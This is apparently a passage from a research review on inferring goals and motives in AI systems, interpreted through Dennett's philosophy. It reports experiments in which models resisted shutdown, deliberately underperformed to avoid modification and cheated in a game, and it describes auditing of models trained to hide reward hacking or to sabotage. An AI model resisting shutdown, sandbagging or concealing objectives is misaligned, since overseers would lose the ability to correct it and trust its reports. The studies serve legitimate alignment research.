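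goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random would give 15 cm, the model is capable of 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3. A less capable model that also builds a 17 cm tower, the tallest it can manage, scores 1.

The researchers estimated ability by testing each step of a task separately. Models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was off by roughly 10%, so a good estimate required several readings. The researchers first asked the models for the height of one block and recorded the errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The simulated towers show what a model could achieve if it measured as carefully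 in the full task as it did in the simple one.

Most of the eight models fell short of their estimated ability on at least some tasks, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The length of the text the models had to process didn't explain the drop. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its estimated ability. These models date from early 2025 or before and are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

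A low score shows that something other than inability held the model back, but not what. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their output short and finish promptly. A model with that goal would take too few measurements, and so would one that wrongly believed a single reading was enough. A high number of measurements can also mislead, because some weaker models got stuck repeating the same action. An observer who only counted measurements could mistake this for persistence, as the overtrained rats' habit could be mistaken for commitment to a goal.

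### When a shutdown interrupts the task

The best-known dispute about a language model's motives began in 2025 with an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. Clark (2025) describes the experiment in *Import AI 414*. Models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic worked through basic maths problems, and after the third, each model was told that requesting another would shut down the computer. Some OpenAI models interfered with the shutdown so that they could keep working, in some runs even after being instructed to allow it. All the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied when given that instruction.

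A model that resists shutdown might want to survive, or it might want to finish the maths problems and treat the shutdown as an obstacle. It might also be unsure which of two instructions ranks higher, since the user has asked it both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested these explanations, mainly on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times. The table shows what each motive predicts if it is strong enough to override instructions, and how often the model complied at once.

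| What the model was told | Wants to survive | Wants to finish the task | Unsure which instruction ranks higher | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | Resists | Resists | May resist | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | Resists | Resists | May resist | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown ranks above all other instructions | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
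| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | Resists | Complies | Complies | 100% |

The 7% counts only runs in which the model immediately asked for the next problem. The other 93% were not all sabotage, since the model often tried to submit its answers early or save its work. Sometimes it did nothing, apparently misinterpreting this as the way to accept a shutdown, so the clearer wording also told it to keep asking for the next problem.

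Only uncertainty about the instructions fits every row. The researchers also gave the two clearer versions to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. For those exact wordings, no failures in 1,000 runs suggests a true failure rate below about 0.3%, and no failures in 500 suggests a rate below about 0.6%.

The table rules out only strong motives. A model with a mild preference for continuing to run and a stronger one for following explicit instructions would behave as Gemini did in the last three rows. Google DeepMind accepts this and concludes that wording affects the results too much for the experiment to measure a mild preference.

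The threat of being wiped is also a weaker test than it seems, because the model may not have believed it. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply without advance warning, its written reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. There were fewer failures after a warning, but 89% of them included such doubts. A model that thinks the threat is staged has no reason to act on a desire to survive, even if it has one.

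### What remained in dispute

Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but didn't remove it in every model. In Google DeepMind's version of the experiment, Palisade's wordings also worked less well than the wording that had produced full compliance. Palisade reported two other results that confusion alone doesn't explain. Resistance increased when the shutdown instruction was moved from the user's message to the developer's, although developers' instructions normally take priority. Making the maths problems harder made almost no difference, which counts against an explanation found in one model's reasoning, that the remaining problems were too simple to leave undone.

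Palisade's researchers nevertheless agree that the models were mostly trying to complete the task, and say they never attributed the resistance to a general will to survive. In *Help keep AI under human control* (December 2025), Palisade Research writes that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore harder to interrupt.

A critic of the Google DeepMind study argued in the discussion below it that a drive to finish the task is a worrying explanation rather than a reassuring one. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so a model that works this out for a maths problem could work it out for many other tasks. On this view, the clearer instruction merely outweighed that reasoning in one case. One of the researchers replied that the model had noticed only that a shutdown would prevent this particular task, and that the results could be explained without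 a general tendency to preserve itself. The critic didn't accept this distinction. Both accounts fit every row of the table, and they predict different behaviour only in longer and more varied tasks.

In a later University of California study, reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to keep other AI models running. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the way people protect one another, be averse to harming other agents, or have something resembling solidarity with other AIs. All three explanations predict that a model will protect another model. An experiment that threatened a human colleague's interests instead would help distinguish solidarity among AIs from a broader aversion to harm.

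UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that researchers find such behaviour by deliberately searching for it, so it is unclear how often it occurs in ordinary use. Palisade Research similarly concedes that the field's experiments mostly prove that a model can behave in a certain way, but not when or why it does.

### A deliberately low score and an awkward email

Two related studies from 2026 also changed the instructions given to models, this time to investigate other suspicious behaviour. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, gave models an arithmetic test along with a document stating that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have knowledge removed. The models could score nearly 100%, but DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, and o3 did so in 32%. These low scores look like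 an attempt to avoid being altered.

R1's written reasoning suggested another motive. The prompt included a sentence about wanting to determine whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often inferred from this and the document that the user wanted a low score. Gerson and Aditya deleted the sentence and lengthened the document. In one version they also moved the consequences of a high score into a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but the developers had removed the passage so that models wouldn't see it. R1's rate of low scores fell to 4.2%, about what ordinary errors would produce, and o3's fell to zero.

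Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about what the user wanted explained the low scores. Their evidence for R1 includes its reasoning as well as the change in its behaviour. They are less sure about o3, because they could not read its full reasoning. But besides clarifying the user's wishes, their changes made the consequences less prominent and presented them as something a model wasn't meant to consider. A model that cared a little about being deployed might have stopped acting on that concern because of these other changes. Deleting only the ambiguous sentence would be a cleaner test.

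In a companion study, Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, acknowledge the general problem, which is that an experimenter can't always tell what a change to a prompt has changed for the model. They still consider such changes by far the best way to check a hypothesis about motives. Their most detailed case concerns Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that they asked to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed the problem in the email. The researchers then altered the files or the recipient:

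| Change | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Harmless document in place of the one about surveillance | 0% |
| Ethical concerns removed | 35% |
| Several concerns removed together | about 3% |
| Email addressed to the company's board | 88% |
| Addressed to a reporter | 29% |
| Addressed to a regulator | 23% |
| Addressed to a landlord | 11% |

The goal of exposing wrongdoing fits the first two rows, but it doesn't predict the low rates for the reporter and the regulator, who could do most about the surveillance. Disclosure was more common when the recipient had money at stake. Ethical concerns had the largest single effect, but concerns about the law and about protecting investors each had an effect too, so no single motive explains the behaviour. Some effects appeared only when several changes were combined. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at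 first, but lowered the disclosure rate from 18% to 13% once the researchers had removed several other reasons to disclose. Testing one motive at a time could miss an effect like that.

The model's own explanations didn't settle the matter. It endorsed many motives at once, and the one it cited most often was not the one with the largest effect. Another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, sometimes cheated in a guessing game by looking up the answer. According to a reader's discussion of *Why did my model do that?*, the model called this legitimate 80% of the time when the researchers asked it to explain what it had just done, but never when they showed it the same record as someone else's. The reader doubts that answers so dependent on the wording of the question reflect a fixed motive. But a person might also judge their own cheating more kindly than a stranger's, so the discrepancy is stronger evidence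 that the explanations are unreliable than that the model has no fixed motive.

### Planted objectives

Nobody knows what motives the models in these studies had, so the studies' conclusions could not be checked against the truth. In 2025, Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by training a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so (described in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. In a later test of this kind, investigators who could only converse with the models or sample their output failed to identify those trained to underperform on purpose.

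People can play such a game only once, since they then know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI systems as investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that uncovered a planted goal and another that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated investigator identified three models the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones. Five models is a small sample, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

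Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with its target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

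| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Investigator writes the start of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three successful tools work only on the model's inputs and outputs, and they helped only when a second AI system generated many varied prompts for them. Without those prompts, the investigator did no better than with chat alone. Tools that read or altered activations modestly raised the average on the easiest targets, from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made results slightly worse on the targets trained most strongly against confessing. The attempt to make targets more honest backfired because the targets admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

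The investigator's success depended more on how the researchers planted a behaviour than on access to the model's internals. They trained half the targets on documents that described the behaviour. When asked to continue plain text, these targets tended to reproduce that kind of document, which is almost like showing the investigator the training data, so it found the behaviour in up to 87% of runs. The other half learned from example conversations that didn't describe the behaviour. When these targets also had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

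The investigator sometimes failed because it did not think of the right test. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this behaviour by chatting, because the target acts like an ordinary assistant unless the user claims to work at Anthropic. When the investigator had the target write users' messages, many of them said the user worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tried claiming to work at different AI companies, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two targets with the weaker training against confession and in 14 of 16 on the other.

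In other cases, the investigator had the evidence but attributed the wrong motive. One target model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The investigator read summaries describing this and concluded that the model was flattering the user. Flattery could explain a burst of enthusiasm. To rule it out, the investigator could have checked whether the enthusiasm kept rising when the user had nothing to be flattered about.

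Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them changes only a small part of a model and leaves recognisable traces. The researchers also know what they trained the model to do, but they don't necessarily know what it learned. The same is true of the rewards that Beigi and colleagues recovered from language models.

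### Descriptions that double as instructions

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that beliefs and goals are harder to identify in language models than in animals. This is partly because an observer can usually guess what an animal wants, and partly because a language model's beliefs seem to change with the prompt, and a prompt can serve two functions at once.

The researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen. Under ordinary questioning it kept to this identity, as if it had accepted the claim. In another test, they gave Gemini the role of a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the US president. It assured the president that all was well, but wrote stage directions about its own posture and steady voice. With prompts of this second kind, it nearly always dropped the role when asked to stop. The first prompt seems to have changed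 what the model believed, while the second led it to act a part. Both prompts described a situation, and an experimenter could easily have expected them to have the same effect.

Describing a situation to a language model may also work as a request, whereas moving a mouse's cheese asks nothing of the mouse. R1 apparently treated a statement about deployment as a request for a low score, and Gemini considered whether the shutdown warning was a puzzle to solve. In both cases, an experimenter who meant to test a desire also changed how the model interpreted its task.

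A conversation also provides less evidence than a rat's behaviour does. If a person says a bridge is unsafe and then walks across it, the walk is better evidence of what they believe than the claim. When a model only converses, its statements can be checked only against its other statements. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that models acting as agents, for example by writing and running code, may be better subjects for this reason, though behaviour in natural settings also has more rival explanations.

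However, language models are easier to experiment on than rats in some ways. Experimenters can run a model a thousand times from the same starting point and change a single sentence. A rat carries its experience of one devaluation test into the next, but a model can start every run with no memory of the last. Palisade Research adds that researchers can often study a model's activations and written reasoning. In the shutdown and arithmetic experiments, the explanation that later held up best came from that reasoning. Written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, but it can suggest a motive to test.

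Attributing beliefs to language models also works well in everyday use. A programmer who sees a model typing commands for the wrong software tool guesses that it thinks the project uses that tool, corrects the prompt, and gets the right commands. The model's goal is hardly in doubt, because the programmer has just set it and the model has little reason to pursue anything else. As with the tennis players, knowing the goal makes the belief much easier to infer. The shutdown experiments lacked this advantage because the model's goal was itself in question.

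Training a belief or a goal into a model doesn't fully supply one either, because researchers must still check that the training worked, using the same behavioural tests they would use on any other model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares this to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation looks better. Similarly, the model that praised Anthropic's researchers may be trying to please them or may just respond to the company's name. An auditor who reports the praise succeeds either way. Telling the model that a researcher from Anthropic would be pleased only by blunt criticism could help separate the two explanations, because a model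 that wanted to please should then criticise, while one that responds to the name should keep praising.

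## Whether a goal is anything more than what predicts best

All the cases so far depend on the assumption that an agent has a goal and that a model of the agent can get that goal wrong. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has a belief or a desire if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes it, and that nothing further has to be true of the system. If he is right, an agent has a goal because attributing that goal to it best predicts its behaviour, so predictive success is more than evidence for the goal.

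### The intentional stance

Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Suppose an onlooker hears a woman on the phone repeat her husband's news that he is bringing his boss home early for dinner, then tell him to buy wine on the way. The onlooker can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. Dennett imagines a Martian who makes the same prediction by tracking every particle involved. The Martian doesn't need to attribute beliefs or desires to anyone, but would still miss an objective pattern. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and voice, and the market will respond to all of them in the same way.

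Dennett argues that, on this view, a lectern does not have a goal just because it behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. His reason is that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its desire to match, so the desire gave us no new predictive power. The same argument applies to the log-probability reward, which a modeller can write down only after learning how often the agent takes each action.

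A thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it makes its "desire" a desire for warmth. Dennett imagines adding an eye that detects shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, fewer interpretations fit. He thinks that for a human being only one remains in practice, though others are always possible in principle. On this view, an observer who has seen a mouse only in a corridor is much like someone interpreting a simple thermostat, because several different goals would fit what they have seen.

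In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern exists in data if the data can be described in fewer bits than it takes to list them in full, whether or not anyone has found that shorter description. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form regular stripes with a few errors, a sender can use fewer bits by describing the stripes and listing the errors.

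One person may describe data with a simple pattern and tolerate many errors, while another describes the same data with a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Dennett holds that both patterns may be real and that the choice between them depends on the observer's purpose. For the maze-solving network, "it wants the cheese" is the simple pattern, and the regression that also used distances is the complicated one.

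The same can happen when people interpret a person. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each attribute beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their accounts broadly agree but differ in places, because each idealises her behaviour in a different way. They sometimes disagree about what she will do, even on important matters, and each is sometimes right. Dennett concludes that there need not be a deeper fact that settles which beliefs and desires are truly hers.

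Philosophers call views of this kind *interpretationism*, and some now apply them to language models. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses models that make up a new name for a new thing. If a model only passes on what people have written, as a photocopier does, it is hard to explain how the new name refers to anything. An interpretationist can answer that the model intends the name to refer to the thing, as long as that intention explains the model's behaviour well. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) call their version objective interpretationism. On this view, beliefs and desires are like tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology includes them. A more cautious option is to define "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" in the same way and leave open whether they are real beliefs and desires.

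### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a candidate goal and ask how well an agent pursuing it, with some degree of competence, would predict the actual agent. For each level of success that an agent could have, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible. In environments like those in the earlier sections, these are softmax policies, one for each value of β, which is 1 divided by the noise σ. The score is then:

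score = the maximum over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π_β(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the softmax policy assigns to the agent's action, and *n* is the number of available actions. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over the agent's actual behavior. The second logarithm is the score from guessing at random, so the result measures how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than guessing does.

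In the paper's example, cheese appears on the left or right of a mouse with equal chance, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The goal is worth 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Under the softmax policy, the odds of going towards the cheese are *e* to the power 2β. The policy fits best when β is log 2, or about 0.69, which makes the odds 4 to 1. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

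The score doesn't depend on the units the modeller uses for reward, because β adjusts to compensate. But β can also be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a possible fix, which is to make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance. This convention would rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's mouse that hates cheese and chooses badly, but without any evidence against it.

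### When another goal beats the true one

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on a windy 4-by-10 grid, where an agent crosses from one top corner to the other without being blown off a cliff. They scored each agent on the reward they had written and on a second reward, defined over positions, that a neural network fitted to the agent's behaviour.

| Agent | Score for the true reward | Score for the fitted reward |
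|---|---|---|
| Best policy, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Best policy, two goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Best policy, three goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Best policy, four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random choice 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random choice 50% of the time | 0.2 | 2.9 |

Apart from a small rise at four squares, the true reward scores lower when there are more goal squares, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The fitted reward should never score lower than the true one if the network can represent both, but the search for it can miss the best answer, as seems to have happened in the first row.

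In all the other rows, a different reward predicts the agent better than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues explain this for the agents with several goal squares. These agents head for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that includes only those squares predicts their movements more sharply. MacDermott and colleagues don't explain the large gap for the agents that sometimes choose at random. One likely cause is that a softmax planner makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, while these agents are as likely to choose at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. The fitted reward may be compensating for a wrong assumption about the planner.

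If the goal were simply whatever scored best here, the agent with four goal squares would want only the nearest ones. An interpretationist can avoid this conclusion by asking what the agent would do from other starting points. If its policy is the best one from every starting point, it would go to a farther goal square when placed beside it, which the narrower goal wouldn't predict.

### Goals or fixed rules

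A comparison with random choice is not enough to distinguish a goal from a habit. An overtrained rat presses its lever far more than chance would predict, so the goal of getting food could score well even if the rat no longer presses for the food. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead compare goals with fixed rules. An "agent" in their sense acts to achieve something, while a "device" responds directly to its input. They begin with even odds between the two and update on the observed path:

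P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

One experiment compared an agent hypothesis with a device hypothesis for a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis covers the goals of reaching each balloon, with any rate of mistakes. The device hypothesis covers rules that choose a move from the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device, by over 200 million to 1. One that went straight to a balloon was an agent by about 940 to 1. One that took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough was also an agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1, because simple rules rarely lead to a balloon that is so hard to reach. The rule "turn when you meet a wall" explained a triangle that followed the walls better than any of the four goals did, even though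 its movement looked purposeful.

Whether something is judged an agent or a device depends on which hypotheses the observer allows. In another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. This path favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 if the observer allowed for agents that change goals, and a device by about a trillion to 1 if not. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their probability subjective because it includes the observer's background knowledge and biases.

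### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples involve goals that the agent can't make any more or less likely to be achieved. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. The same is true of a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, and of a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

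MacDermott and colleagues' score already handles these cases. They prove that it is zero for any goal the agent can't affect, because the softmax policy is then the same as random guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but object that zero is also the highest possible score in the maze without cheese, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, since a mouse may well want cheese when there is none, and MacDermott and colleagues agree that a low score may only mean a lack of evidence. For the black hole, Rajcic and Søgaard think the answer depends on how the modeller describes the situation. But if both routes are worth the same, the score for that goal is zero. It can be above zero only if the modeller changes the goal, for instance by valuing one route more.

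Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, only the protein in it, or relief from hunger. When these goals predict the same actions, they get the same score. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues implies that if the mouse's moves affect whether it eats only by determining where it ends up, some goal about where it ends up must score at least as high as any goal about eating. An observer therefore can't tell from the score that the mouse goes to the square in order to eat. Experiments can help distinguish such goals, as they did when researchers spoiled the rats' food, but somebody has to think of each rival goal first.

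In the objection about several agents, two mice choose their moves at the same time. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it can't tell whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. When calculating the score, we can treat a rival with fixed habits as part of the environment, but not one that adapts. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't imply that the mice have no goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence.

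They also doubt that looking inside a system will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that their weights share no common sign of it. But sorting data points is a weak example of having a goal, and the program saw only the weights, not how the networks used them. In the maze-solving network, researchers found activations that tracked the cheese, and they redirected the network by editing those activations.

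Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only the relation between a system and the model used to study it. In a sense this is right, because the modeller chooses the candidate goals, the kind of planner and the situations. But having made those choices, the modeller can't then choose the score. Dennett similarly wrote that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective". A car's speed also depends on what it is measured against, but it isn't a matter of opinion.

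### Predictions about situations that have not happened

In the corridor, where the cheese was always on the right, a mouse that goes right 95% of the time scores 0.49 for wanting cheese, for wanting to reach the right end and for liking to move right. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left in half the runs, and the mouse goes to it 95% of the time, wanting cheese still scores 0.49. The other two goals score zero, because the mouse now goes right only half the time.

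An interpretationist has good reason to care about the second set of runs even if nobody carries them out. Dennett required a system to be "reliably and voluminously predictable", and twenty runs down one corridor don't show that. In *Real Patterns* he also treated a predictive pattern as a causal claim that experimenters can test by changing the conditions. His example is a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which should draw more people in New York than in Tokyo. Changing the sign's colour or lettering should affect the turnout less than changing what it means to the people who see it.

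An interpretationist can agree that the CoinRun networks did not want the coin, since that goal stopped predicting their behaviour once the researchers moved the coin. A good fit in one setting is weak evidence of a goal on this view too, because the interpretation has to predict best across all the relevant situations, and the observer has seen only a few.

The score proposed by MacDermott and colleagues doesn't yet meet this standard. It covers only the situations the agent encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring an agent under deliberate changes might separate its true goals from ones that merely fit the agent's behavior, but they leave this to future work.

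*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a related test to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. When a user asked whether someone with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. The paper concludes that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance there, because it changed its advice once that outcome was guaranteed. The test needs no access to the model's beliefs. But the added sentence may have led GPT-4 to interpret the question as a request for the next step in first aid. Small changes in wording have altered how other models interpreted their task.

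An interpretationist still has to say which situations the predictions must cover. If a CoinRun network would only ever play levels with the coin at the end, getting the coin and reaching the end would be equally good interpretations of its goal for every practical purpose. Someone who intends to use the network elsewhere has to consider more situations, and may have to guess which ones.

### Where the two sides still differ

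Some different goals predict the same behavior in every possible situation. For example, the extra rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell attached to moves between states left the best policy unchanged under any dynamics. An interpretationist can treat two such goals as two descriptions of one pattern. Dennett reports that the philosopher Donald Davidson likened rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thought this understated the difference between interpretations that make different predictions, but the comparison suits goals that always make the same ones. A realist, who thinks that a goal is a further fact about the agent, can reply that perhaps only one of the two goals drives the agent.

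A mouse that hates cheese and always picks the move it likes least behaves exactly like one that loves cheese and chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't rule out the first description. Dennett can reject it because his method attributes to a system the beliefs and desires that it *ought* to have. On his view, the assumption that an agent is roughly rational is part of what it means to have a desire, so a desire that the mouse always acts against isn't a desire at all. This implies that badly irrational agents may have no definite goals. Dennett accepts this for people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, and says that there is no fact about exactly what they believe and want. The same might be true of a woman who sets out for lunch every day and buys a doughnut.

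The other disagreement is about what goes on inside the agent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern in a person's behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thought such structures might well exist, but that people could have beliefs without them. He argued that an internal state represents something only because of the part it plays in regulating behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine both the internal representations of language models and their dispositions to act. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* discusses classifying an internal state as a belief, desire or intention by the role it plays, and argues that current tools for reading such states can't do this reliably in standard cases.

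Dennett's view and Fodor's are closer than they look. An interpretationist can count activations and processing times among the things that a good interpretation should predict, and MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their score to a network's internal states. Dennett also argued that very few kinds of mechanism could produce flexible behaviour. The two views disagree about a machine that acts exactly like a mouse in every situation by looking up each move in an enormous list. Fodor's view implies that the machine wants nothing, while Dennett's implies that it wants cheese as much as the mouse does. But Dennett pointed out that making a system handle even 10% more inputs can multiply its complexity, so a list long enough to cover everything a mouse might meet would be impossible to build.
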